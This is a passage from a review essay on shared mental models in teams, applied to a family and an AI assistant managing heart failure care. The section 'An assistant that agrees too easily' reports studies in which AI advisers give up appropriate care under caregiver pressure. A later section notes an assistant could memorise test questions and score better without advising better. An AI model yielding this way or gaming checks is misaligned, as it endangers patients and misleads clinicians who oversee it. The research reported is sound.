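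Scores for individual tasks are more informative than the averages. Similarity on who should check the patient's position on the table was 38% in one operation and 39% in the other, barely better than chance, because each group tended to think the job was its own. Similarity on when to tell the intensive care unit about a stabbing victim was 57%, worse than chance for that question. Most of the surgeons put this step at the start, while most of the others put it in the second half.

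Each group also claimed about half of the 20 tasks, so the three groups together claimed 28 or 29. Two people who both claim a job may do it twice, but if each assigns it to the other, it may not get done, which is much more dangerous if the job is calling the heart failure nurse. A similarity score counts both kinds of disagreement as zero, which is one reason to doubt that the score alone would predict harm.

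*Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training* examines whether training can raise such scores. The study covered 186 people in 29 trauma teams from six hospitals. Each team spent six hours practising five emergencies in its own trauma room. Fifteen teams, chosen by coin toss, also used a set of seven checklists, while the other 14 followed the standard procedure without them.

| Similarity within teams | Checklists: before → after | No checklists: before → after |
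|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for what | 61% → 74% | 62% → 71% |
| Who tells whom | 81% → 83% | 80% → 82% |

Agreement rose in both groups. The checklists made no significant difference, although the result for responsibility came close (p = 0.06). Every team had some training, so the trial can't separate the effect of training from that of answering the same questions twice. It shows that agreement about responsibility can start low in experienced teams and rise within a day.

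Neither study recorded what happened to real patients. The Auckland researchers aimed only to measure how far team members agreed before operating on a simulated patient. The trauma trial's researchers left it to future studies to find out whether higher agreement makes teams perform better or keeps patients safer. Studies of patients and their caregivers have looked at both agreement and health, but they cannot easily show which comes first.

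### Teams with an AI member

When one team member is a machine, researchers don't even agree on how to produce the score. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* leaves open how to quantify these models, and concludes that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures are holding the idea back. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, found that no study had yet quantitatively linked shared mental models in human-AI teams to team performance.

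Schmutz and colleagues report that human-AI teams usually do worse than all-human teams when the work is closely intertwined, and they give poor shared understanding as one reason. Without numbers to support it, this explanation is a plausible guess. It fits one experiment they describe, a simulated emergency in which all-human teams reported more shared understanding than mixed teams and also performed better. But all-AI teams performed best in that experiment.

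Another of their examples shows that people's impressions can mislead. Laboratory participants said that having an AI on the team made it harder to build a shared understanding. Their "AI" teammate was actually a person, so the complaint must have come from what they expected of a machine. If the daughter reports that the assistant doesn't understand the plan, she too may be reacting to chatbots in general.

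An experimenter can test whether a shared mental model improves performance by controlling how good the model is. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, did this with pairs of one person and one AI system making decisions together, varying how correct their models of the task were and how complete their models of each other were. Pairs with a shared mental model made faster and more accurate decisions. Performance also improved when each had a model of the other, but when only one did, some aspects of performance improved and others got worse.

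For the family, a one-sided model would mean that the daughter knows the assistant can't contact the clinic, while the assistant has no information about her habit of asking only when she has already made up her mind. Walsh's results suggest that giving the assistant this information might help. But they come from decision tasks that the experimenter designed, where somebody knew the right answer and could build it into the system. Those conditions are very different from a family using a general-purpose chatbot at home.

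*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a task closer to an ordinary chat. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know they share. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1 by typing messages. One partner could see a pattern of four tiles, and the other had to build it from instructions, choosing from 24 tiles, many of them similar. Half of the participants gave the instructions and half followed them. In half of the pairs, the instruction giver could also see the other's board.

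Pairs with a shared view of the board built the exact pattern more often than pairs without one. The pairs without a shared view also asked for fewer clarifications, made fewer corrections, and mostly accepted what the other had written. When people do such tasks with each other and can't see the board, they usually make up for it by talking and checking more. In one exchange, a participant asked whether a tile was right, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next tile.

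Accuracy also didn't improve over the four puzzles, even though the same tiles kept coming back and the partners had begun to use the same terms, which is one measure of convergence. People adapted to the model, for instance by adopting its identification numbers for the tiles.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, each version of the task had only ten people, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. But the family's assistant is nearly always like a partner who can't see the board, because it can't see the pill box, the scale or the mother's ankles unless somebody sends a photograph.

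### An assistant that agrees too easily

The correlations found in work teams come from people who can all keep their own view when others disagree. A chatbot that gives in to its user could raise the family's convergence score while making the care worse. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 cases in which one party asks for advice and another lives with the result. The cases covered adult children asking about an elderly parent, parents asking about a child, and owners asking about a pet.

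Each case had a correct course of action and a worse one, both drawn from clinical guidelines. Another language model played the caregiver for up to five messages, sometimes asking neutrally and sometimes pressing for the worse option. The patient's medical facts stayed the same throughout. The researchers counted how often an adviser that began with appropriate advice later gave inappropriate advice.

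Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned appropriate care in about 19% of neutral conversations, where the caregiver applied no pressure. When the caregiver wanted the worse option, the figure was 7% at the first reply, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth message. Across the six models tested in all three kinds of care, pressing for the worse option raised the failure rate by 10 to 51 percentage points over neutral conversations. The rate of failures in which the model recommended or allowed what the caregiver had asked for rose by 19 to 57 points.

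A caregiver's emotional or authoritative manner made little difference by itself. Every model gave way most often when the caregiver preferred the worse option and also cited practical difficulties. GPT-5.6 Sol gave way in 34% of cases when the caregiver only expressed the preference, and in 65% when the caregiver also stressed what was manageable. For example, a daughter might write that she can't keep ringing the clinic every time her mother's ankles swell, which is a reasonable concern.

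In 112 of the cases about older adults, the patients could plausibly have asked for themselves. For these cases, Mishra and colleagues compared a preference voiced by the patient with the same preference voiced by the adult child, and found that both affected the advice about equally. The models also often answered without asking what the patient wanted. So the assistant may come to match whichever of the two women is typing, without giving the patient's preference extra weight.

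A language model judged the advice, and the simulated caregivers kept pushing for longer than many real ones would. Two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of the conversations also saw more failures when the caregiver pressed for the worse option. A daughter who reads only the first reply runs a smaller risk, because all but one of the models failed in their first reply in only 2% to 8% of cases. Mishra and colleagues didn't score mental models, but their results imply that rising convergence between a caregiver and an assistant can be a bad sign. The nurse would need to know whose mental model had changed, and whether it was now closer to the reference model.

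### Families

No published study appears to have scored how similarly a patient, a caregiver and an AI assistant understand a treatment plan, or followed them to see whether the scores predicted anything. A few studies compare some of these parties in other ways.

*One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. It compares four sets of answers to 85 questions that relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions had posted on an online forum. The answers came from other caregivers on the forum, four physicians, ChatGPT, and a system called CareGPT. CareGPT was built on the same model as ChatGPT, but before answering it looked up four similar discussions in a store of more than 50,000 caregivers' posts.

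Ni and colleagues compared the answers on 28 measures, from sentence length to expressions of sympathy. Caregivers told stories from their own experience and covered a wide range of topics, including legal and financial worries. Physicians were brief and kept to clinical advice. The AI answers were long, formal, polite and about as informative as the physicians', but gave a narrow range of advice. CareGPT's answers were very similar to ChatGPT's. Similarly, if a family uploads its notes and letters, the assistant might still sound, and perhaps advise, much as it did before.

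One of the 28 measures resembles a convergence score. For each question, a program calculated how close an answer was in meaning to the physician's answer. This is easy to do on a large scale, but it would be risky for a treatment plan, because a program might give a high score to two opposite instructions that differ by only one word, such as "take a second tablet if your ankles swell" and "never take a second tablet if your ankles swell". The study also compared only texts. The caregivers who had asked the questions didn't report what they understood from the answers, and patients weren't included.

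Other papers are less directly relevant. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, caregivers and medical experts judged five models' answers about surgery for a birth defect in boys. Their overall rankings correlated at 0.89, but with only five models, the confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 1. Caregivers and experts can also agree on which answer is best without understanding it in the same way. *Integrating AI-Powered Chatbots Into Patient Education* (2026) collected the opinions of patients, caregivers and nurses about chatbots. *Rethinking Health Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI should mediate between patients, caregivers and clinicians and reconcile their mental models, but it illustrates the idea with a fictional child with kidney disease and reports no measurements.

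### Whether the thinking happens in the conversation

Some team researchers would object that even a study of families' scores wouldn't help, because the scores measure the wrong thing. Nancy Cooke and colleagues developed a theory called interactive team cognition. According to *Team Cognition as Interaction*, a team's cognition is the activity of its members interacting in a particular context, and researchers should measure it at the level of the team. On this view, adding up what individuals know, or comparing their answers, would miss it.

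Suppose the mother doesn't know what a weight gain means, and the daughter doesn't know what her mother weighs. Every morning the mother reads her weight out over the phone, and the daughter compares it with Monday's and tells her when to call the nurse. They might score badly on accuracy and convergence when tested separately, but the mother always calls the nurse on time because the daily phone call lets them combine what they know. Another mother and daughter who gave identical, correct answers would score higher on a questionnaire, even if they weren't speaking to each other.

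The objection gets stronger as time passes. Lindley and colleagues studied three groups, including their own, that worked with AI agents over several months, and found that shared documents can stay the same while their meaning for the work changes. Their own group kept its goals, specifications and the transcripts of 186 meetings in a shared store. The agents consulted the written goals first, but the group's thinking had often changed in conversation, so an agent could keep following a goal after the people had dropped it.

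Similar misunderstandings arose when the documents were not at fault. Members of a machine learning team said they had believed they were all pursuing one objective, but each had a slightly different idea of what counted as success, and the differences grew unnoticed between meetings. In a team of scientists, three people gave three different answers to the same question from an agent. Lindley and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, and nobody has yet tested the framework they build on them. A clinic letter could cause the same problem. Suppose it says to call if the mother gains two kilograms in three days, and the nurse later says on the phone that she should ignore the scale for a week while her new tablets take effect. The call changes what the instruction means, but the letter in the assistant's files stays the same.

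The usual reply is that researchers can measure both the mental models and the interaction. The scientists' example even supports asking people directly, since a question revealed the three different answers. Measuring interaction is harder, but there are ways to try. In *Are you with me?* (2026), a language model searched the conversations of two teams for signs that members understood what they were looking at differently, such as a photographer's remark that "It's giving us different stuff". The team with more of these discrepancies scored 5 out of 19 for identifying targets, and the other scored 8. *Are you with me?* presents this as validation of the method, but that claim is far too strong, because with only two teams, chance alone would put them in the expected order half the time.

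Lindley and colleagues also mention a 2021 method in which a program used team members' actions in simulated healthcare tasks to infer whether their mental models had diverged. The method needs a precise description of the task and of how each member normally behaves. A plan with six concepts might be simple enough to describe precisely, but a family's habits probably aren't.

The flight simulator result raises a problem for both sides. If process fully mediates the effect of convergence, comparing team members' models doesn't improve predictions of performance once their teamwork has been measured, which favours Cooke and colleagues. But convergence also predicted process, which it shouldn't have done if shared models didn't matter. A defender of interactive team cognition could answer that the models were similar because the pairs had already interacted well, and the loop that DeChurch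 and Mesmer-Magnus describe allows for that.

The larger body of evidence doesn't support full mediation. In the 2010 meta-analysis, team cognition accounted for a further 7% of the differences in performance after the researchers controlled for process and for cohesion, the members' attachment to the team. Some of that 7% may be an artefact, because researchers measure process imperfectly and a related measure will pick up part of what the process measure missed. The figure also covers transactive memory, not just shared models. Still, it is a reason to measure shared models even when somebody has already observed the team at work.

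*Shared mental models as moderators of team process-performance relationships* reports that, in teams planning a simulated construction project, good process improved performance more when members had similar models of teamwork. If similar models make coordination more effective, ten phone calls between a mother and daughter who agree about who rings the nurse would achieve more than ten calls between two who don't. Neither a measure of shared models nor a measure of coordination could then replace the other.

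The nurse can observe little of how the mother and daughter work together. A researcher can film a team in a flight simulator, but nobody is going to film the mother's kitchen for six months. Mental models are easier to measure, and measuring them may reveal a weak one before it does any harm. If both women agree, the nurse can also read the written record of their conversations with the assistant to see whether the daughter passes on the morning weight, whether the assistant asks about anything it hasn't been told, and what the women do when it contradicts them. She would still miss the phone calls, where most of the coordination between mother and daughter probably happens.

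### What is different at home

The students in the flight simulator were equals with one task, but family members seldom are, and unequal power could keep shared mental models from leading to good teamwork. The mother may know she should phone about swollen ankles but not do it because her daughter, who does the shopping and drives her to the clinic, thinks the nurse is overworked. *Applying after-action reviews to child and family teams* describes a similar imbalance in child welfare meetings, where caseworkers often give parents' views a low priority and some parents don't know that they are supposed to be leading. Power can also distort the score itself. If the mother has learned to repeat what her daughter tells her, the two will agree on every card, but their score will reflect the mother's obedience rather than a shared understanding.

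Work teams also tend to share their training. Lim and Klein's soldiers had taken the same course, and surgeons and nurses share professional standards. When people who learned the same correct procedure give similar answers, it is most likely because they remember it, which may partly explain why similarity predicts performance in such teams. Family caregivers have no such shared training. In the United States, one adult in five looks after a relative or friend with a serious illness or disability, and many begin without any preparation (Parmanto, Aryoyudanta and colleagues, 2024, *A Reliable and Accessible Caregiving Language Model (CaLM)*). Similar answers in a family could come from the clinic's leaflet, but they could equally come from a neighbour, a television programme or the assistant. Similarity measured without accuracy is therefore probably a worse predictor for families than for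 army teams.

A simulated mission is also short, so the pilots' models have little time to change between the measurement and the result. The mother's plan may run for years, with new tablets, new symptoms and new versions of the assistant. *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* reviewed attempts to help patients, relatives and staff agree on the main goal of care, such as comfort. Video decision aids raised agreement in the short term, but the effect was unstable later. In one study of nursing home residents with advanced dementia, families who had received the aid did not differ from the others after three months, and a difference appeared only by nine months or death. A single score might therefore be of little use for predicting teamwork or care many months later.

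More time also makes shared models less necessary, because the mother and daughter can talk whenever they like. Family members who check with each other, or with the nurse, can manage with models that would be inadequate for a flight crew. They lose that advantage when the mother is alone at six in the morning with a swollen ankle, deciding whether to take ibuprofen.

For these reasons, the correlation in families is probably lower than the 0.33 found in work teams. A study would need about 70 families for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.33, and about 194 if the true correlation is 0.20. The choice of outcome also matters. Everyone wants to prevent hospital admissions, but they depend heavily on how sick the heart is, and a family that understands the plan may have more of them because it calls for help sooner. Whether somebody called the nurse within a day of a two-kilogram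 weight gain is much closer to what the questions about the plan measure.

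## Deciding when to measure, what to flag and how to repair a misunderstanding

A score helps the family only if somebody acts on it, for instance by ringing the daughter about the extra tablet or deleting an old letter from the assistant's files. The nurse can't ring every family about every difference, so she needs rules for when to ask and which answers to act on.

### When to ask

People seem to forget an explanation sooner than they drop a habit. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) describes patients who learned to check their own pulse for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Right after the lesson, 93% could name at least one symptom. Three weeks later, 95% were still checking their pulse every day, but only 45% could name a symptom. If the mother is like them, she will go on weighing herself after she has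 forgotten what a sudden gain means, and her notebook of weights will still look complete. It therefore makes sense to ask her twice, once within a few days to check whether the explanation worked and again about three weeks later to check how much she remembers.

In the 18 studies that Rosa and colleagues reviewed, follow-up came two days to three months after the teaching. The review doesn't identify a best time, so the schedule below is a proposal.

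| What has changed | Whom to ask | What to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| A new plan | Mother, daughter and assistant | Everything in the protocol |
| A new dose | All three | The dose, the pill box and which list is current |
| Discharge from hospital | All three, once the assistant has the new letter | The four situations and the tablets |
| A new caregiver | The new caregiver and the mother | The four situations and who does what |
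| A new version of the assistant, or new documents | The assistant | The questions where a wrong answer is dangerous |

The last change is the easiest to miss, because a company can replace the model behind an assistant without telling its users. The daughter could ask the assistant the same few questions on the first Sunday of each month and send the answers to the nurse. This would be a much weaker test than running each question 20 times, but it might catch a large change.

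### Which differences matter

Most differences between the mother's and the daughter's understanding need no correction. A useful rule is to correct a difference if it could lead someone to do what the plan forbids or leave out what it requires. The daughter's belief in the extra tablet needs correcting for this reason. So does a misunderstanding in which a card sort shows that each woman expects the other to ring the nurse, although neither has a medical fact wrong. But it doesn't matter if only the daughter can read a food label, as long as she does the shopping.

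Different priorities are harder to handle. If the mother cares most about going to church and the daughter about keeping her out of hospital, there is nothing to correct. The nurse should still raise the difference, because the mother might otherwise skip her tablet on Sundays without telling anyone.

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) defines an undetected misunderstanding as a divergence that has passed a threshold without setting off the detector. The nurse has to decide how serious a difference must be before it counts and how readily her test should report one. She should base the first decision on the harm a difference could cause, so that one dangerous answer flags a family whatever its total score. The second depends on how many false alarms she has time for.

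### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 10 of a clinic's 100 families have a dangerous difference. The test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous difference | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No dangerous difference | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 17 flags (47%) are right, even though the test sounds fairly accurate. False alarms outnumber correct flags because families without a dangerous difference are nine times as common as families with one. A nurse who treated every flag as proof would correct nine families who had understood the plan.

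A flag should therefore lead to a second check, such as a ten-minute call in which the nurse describes the situation again and asks what the person would do. If the call confirms 90% of the real problems and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms, about seven real problems and one false alarm remain, and 89% of the confirmed flags are real problems. The 17 calls take just under three hours. The calls can't help the two families the first test missed, which is a reason to make the first test sensitive and leave it to the clinician to rule out false alarms.

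A more sensitive threshold might catch 95% of the dangerous differences but wrongly flag 30% of the families without one. The nurse would make about 36 calls, taking six hours in total, to find one or two more families in danger. That may be worthwhile for a mistake that could put someone in hospital within days, but hardly for a mistake about salt.

Each added question also raises the chance of a false flag. If each of five dangerous questions wrongly flags 10% of the families who understand the plan, and these errors are independent, 41% of those families will get at least one false flag. To keep that share at 10%, each question could wrongly flag only about 2%.

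How likely a flag is to be right also depends on when the nurse asks. If 30 families in 100 misunderstand the plan just after a change of dose, the original test gives 24 true flags and 7 false ones, so 77% of its flags are right. In a quiet month, when only 2 in 100 have a problem, just 14% of its flags are right. This assumes the test is equally accurate at both times.

The assistant needs a stricter rule than the family does, and a single run that recommends the extra tablet should be enough for a flag. If 1 of 20 runs recommends it, the true rate may be around 5%. At that rate, a mother who asked about her ankles every week for a year would have a 93% chance of getting that advice at least once, if each answer is independent. Even 20 correct runs can't rule out an error rate as high as 14%.

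### Noticing a misunderstanding between questionnaires

Few families would put up with a full set of questions every month, so it would help to detect misunderstandings from what people do or say, as some researchers have tried to do. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that infers beliefs from actions. It starts with a guess about how likely a person is to hold each possible belief, then updates the guess after each action, based on how likely someone with each belief would be to take that action.

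For the mother, the method might start with a 10% chance that she has the wrong rule about calling. Suppose patients who know the rule still fail to call within a day of a two-kilogram gain 20% of the time, and patients who don't know it fail 90% of the time. After one gain without a call, the chance that she has the wrong rule is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 33%. After a second, it is 69%. The nurse would have good reason to phone her after the first, but the mother would already have failed to call once.

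Seo and colleagues used a program to try to warn of a mistake before it happened. In one simulated task, a surgeon asks a trainee anaesthetist for protamine, a drug that restores blood clotting after heart surgery. The trainee should give it slowly, over five to ten minutes, but may believe it should all be given at once. The trainee held this wrong belief in 155 of 300 simulated operations, and the program had identified 119 of those cases (77%) by the time the surgeon asked for the drug.

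Its overall accuracy at that point was 66%, which implies it also raised about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where the trainee was right. If only one trainee in ten had the wrong belief, the same error rates would produce about 40 false alarms for every 8 correct warnings. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake. A surgeon can clear up a false alarm with a short question, but the nurse would need a phone call for each one.

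In a second simulated task, a nurse fetches an instrument and may have misheard which one the team needs. The program detected 76% of the misunderstandings early in the task and 98.5% by the end. No real people took part in either task, and the program had the exact rules that produced each simulated person's behaviour. Nobody has such rules for a real mother and daughter.

Other researchers look for misunderstandings in conversation. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, give the example of a manager who tells an engineer to learn "Torch". The engineer agrees and studies the modern version, but the manager means an old one. The transcript shows no sign of a problem, so Liu and colleagues have a language model read it and write multiple-choice questions, which each person answers separately. If two people choose different options, they have probably understood something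 differently.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 300 artificial conversations with hidden disagreements built in. GPT-5.4, the best of nine general models, found 58% of these disagreements, and about 45% of its questions were useful. Its F1, a score that combines those two figures, was 49.5%, compared with 32% when it only listed the disagreements it suspected. When it was also given the speakers' private goals and assumptions, its F1 rose to 82%, so the main obstacle was that the conversations lacked the necessary information. Newer models may do better, but they face the same obstacle.

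Liu and colleagues also trained a small model for the job and tried it on 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. It found an average of 2.9 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced, while GPT-5.4 found 1.9. The participants accepted 94.5% of the differences that the small model's questions revealed. But it found only 53% of the disagreements that at least one of the three models in the comparison found.

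A family could use this method easily. With everyone's permission, a model could read the transcript of an appointment and write three questions, such as "If her ankles swell on Saturday, who rings the nurse?" The mother and daughter would then answer separately by text. The questions would probably miss mistakes about anything that didn't come up at the appointment, such as the ibuprofen in the cupboard.

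Having a model infer what people believe is less reliable than asking them. In *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), 25 pairs of people worked together to copy a route from one map to another and recorded what they had been thinking at each of 2,987 actions. The study then tested how well four general models could predict these records. For the people drawing the route, the models correctly predicted how clear the shared goal seemed 64% to 75% of the time, but the person's own reasoning only 52% to 60% of the time. For the people giving directions, the figures were 35% to 56% for the goal and 23% to 32% for reasoning. Reasoning was harder to predict partly because that question had more possible answers.

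Models can also attribute beliefs to people without evidence. In the search task that Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied, people working only from the conversation attributed 233 unsupported beliefs and goals to the two searchers, while the three models attributed between 446 and 1,510. These counts come from other runs of language models and are uncertain, and the three models tested are now old. Still, if an assistant reports that the mother "seems to understand" the two-kilogram rule, the nurse should ask the mother.

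It also helps to ask what each person thinks the other means. The mother may know what to do about swollen ankles but be wrong about what her daughter will do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that a system for finding misunderstandings in dialogue found substantially fewer when it did not track what each speaker believed about the other's interpretation.

### Correcting the family

Once the second check confirms a problem, the nurse continues teach-back, the usual remedy, until the daughter's answer is right. For a practical task, the daughter shows what she would do.

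Of the 18 teach-back studies that Rosa and colleagues reviewed, 13 concerned heart failure and five were randomized trials. Knowledge and self-care usually improved. In a trial by Oh and colleagues, teach-back improved self-care a week after discharge but made no significant difference to unplanned use of health care after a month. Hospitals that included teach-back in a larger discharge programme reported fewer readmissions. In one such programme, the readmission rate after heart bypass surgery fell from 26% to 12%, but other parts of the programme could account for the fall. White and colleagues found no significant link between answering teach-back questions correctly in hospital and avoiding readmission.

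The evidence on medication errors is more encouraging. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026) reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*. In a trial by Carroll and colleagues, parents took home a new liquid medicine for their child. When researchers later watched them measure a dose, 30% of those given teach-back, picture instructions and a demonstration made an error, compared with 54% of those given standard advice.

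It is unclear how much of this benefit comes from teach-back itself. In the trial that comes closest to isolating its effect, Chen and colleagues taught 85 caregivers how much toothpaste to put on a small child's brush. Everyone saw a picture of the right amount, and adding teach-back made no significant difference. That instruction is simple, and teach-back may help more with a rule that has several conditions. It takes only a few minutes, so the nurse has little to lose by using it, preferably with pictures and a demonstration.

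Almost a third of the parents in Carroll and colleagues' trial still made an error after the better teaching, so the nurse should test the daughter again a week or two later. The test should use a new situation, such as swollen ankles on a bank holiday, because the daughter might remember the old answer without understanding it.

### Correcting the assistant

If the daughter and the assistant share an error, the nurse should correct both on the same day. Otherwise the daughter may ask the assistant about her mother's ankles the following Saturday and get the same wrong advice.

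The family first replaces the outdated letters in both women's accounts with the current one and its date. They also delete saved remarks such as "ibuprofen helps my ankles". If the product allows standing instructions, they can add one: "If Mum's ankles swell more than usual or she gains two kilograms in three days, tell us to ring the nurse. Never suggest changing the dose."

These steps may not be enough. AI models don't always apply corrections, so having the assistant repeat the rule is a poor check. The nurse should send the realistic messages again in new conversations from each account, including one in which the daughter argues for the extra tablet. If any answer is still dangerous, the safest repair is a rule that the family rings the nurse about swelling or sudden weight gain and doesn't ask the assistant.

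### Finding out what went wrong

After a misunderstanding causes a mistake, the family can hold an after-action review, a structured discussion of what people expected, what happened and why. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) reports that military teams typically sort errors into perception, decision-making and execution. Suppose the nurse never heard that the mother had gained two kilograms. The mother may not have noticed the gain, may have decided that an extra tablet would be enough, or may have rung and found the line busy. Teach-back would help mainly if she had decided to rely on the tablet. If the line was busy, the family needs a second phone number.

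Gu and colleagues adapted the review for a person and an AI who build a house together in the computer game Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can replay the game from both points of view and ask a chatbot why the AI acted as it did. The chatbot answers from a log of the AI's actions and a description of how it makes decisions. They describe a study to test whether this helps but report no results. They also cite earlier research in which a language model's explanations of a robot's behaviour were clear but not consistently accurate. The mother's nurse should therefore read the saved conversation before she relies on the assistant's explanation of its advice.

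Reviewers who start by assuming the family made the mistake can overlook one made by the assistant or the clinic. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for situations where either a robot or a person may lack information. When the person does something unexpected, the robot asks about it. A language model uses the reply to work out which of them is missing a fact. The robot then either updates its plan or explains the fact to the person, who restates it.

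This would have suited the father who had the right dose on an envelope while his daughter and the assistant were using the list from March. If the assistant had treated its list as correct, it would have told the father he was wrong when he was the only one with the right dose. But Moorman and colleagues have only proposed an experiment, in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party and each starts with facts that are correct but incomplete. In a treatment plan, some beliefs are false. The assistant can point out that the envelope and the list differ, but it should let the clinic say which dose is right.

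### An AI that mediates

*Rethinking Health Agents* illustrates its proposed AI mediator with Alex, a fictional 16-year-old with chronic kidney disease. He feels well, but his blood pressure is high, so the clinic prescribes a strict low-salt diet. Alex and his parent agree to it without raising concerns. The parent then gets meal plans from a chatbot, but they don't suit the family's budget, its usual food or Alex's school day. Alex starts eating chips after sports practice and plays it down at home. By the next appointment, he and his parent are arguing about the diet.

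Everyone knew that Alex should eat less salt, but they had different priorities, which a quiz about the plan might have missed. The clinician wanted to protect Alex's kidneys in the long run, the parent wanted him to follow the rules, and Alex wanted to live like his friends. The proposed AI would help him log meals before the appointment, summarise when the diet is hardest to follow, and show how his blood pressure might change if he followed it more or less strictly. The clinician would still decide on treatment, and Alex would keep a say in his care. This is a sensible way to reveal a disagreement about priorities, but nobody has tested it with a family.

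The same research group asked families and clinicians what they would want from such technology. In *Co-designing for the Triad*, Chung, Snyder and colleagues (2026) held online workshops with six kidney patients aged 13 to 17, six caregivers and seven clinicians, with each group meeting separately. Some clinicians had assumed that quiet patients were uninterested. The patients and caregivers explained that the silence often came from fear or anxiety, so those clinicians had the wrong mental model.

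Some clinicians suggested AI software that takes notes during appointments. Many patients and caregivers wanted help outside the clinic, such as games for practising talking to a doctor, and one caregiver suggested letting patients ask questions anonymously. All 19 participants came through one American hospital, and they were imagining tools rather than using them. The workshops are good evidence of what some families find difficult, but they can't show that a mediator would help.

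### Who runs the test and who sees the answers

Having the family's assistant ask the questions, score the answers and explain the mistakes would be convenient but could make the results unreliable. If the assistant's version of the plan mistakenly includes the extra tablet, it might mark the daughter right and the mother wrong. It might also leave out a question about ibuprofen because it hasn't connected the drug with swelling. And if it saved the test questions, it could do better on the next test without giving better advice.

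Researchers have the same conflict of interest when a model judges its own work. In Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's study, each model checked its own account of what the searchers believed. People reviewed these checks for one conversation and found 73% to 88% of them correct. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 both to write the artificial conversations and to judge their quality, so they had a model from another company and two trained people check the results. For the real meetings, they had the participants judge.

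The assistant can still read out the nurse's questions and record which option each person chooses, since comparing two choices requires no judgement. The nurse should keep the reference model, do the scoring herself, and test the assistant using a separate copy of the family's set-up.

Privacy is harder to protect. Alex might tell a clinician about the chips, but not if his parent will see the answer. One teenager in Chung and colleagues' workshops wanted time alone with the medical team, and a caregiver admitted, "I've always spoken for them." Adults can have similar worries. In *CAREMIRROR*, Shi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed a prototype to 14 people who care for a relative with dementia. It tracks the caregiver's own wellbeing and could pass the results to clinicians. The caregivers wanted to control what it passed on, and the interviews suggested that automatic sharing could make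 people less candid.

Less candour would also distort the measurement, since a mother who expects her daughter to read her answers may give the ones her daughter wants. Removing names wouldn't help if only two people answered, because each would know that any answer different from their own came from the other.

Liu and colleagues recommend that everyone consent beforehand and see both the questions and the combined results, so that no one can use the tool to monitor the others. This works well for colleagues in a meeting, but it conflicts with Alex's wish for privacy. A family could share answers about the plan's rules, such as when to ring the nurse, and keep answers about goals, worries and lapses private unless the person agrees to pass them on. The nurse should explain this before the first question and say what she would have to act on even if the person wanted it kept private. If the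 mother then says that she skips her tablet on Sundays to sit through church, the nurse can work out a safer time with her, and the mother can decide whether to tell her daughter why the time changed.
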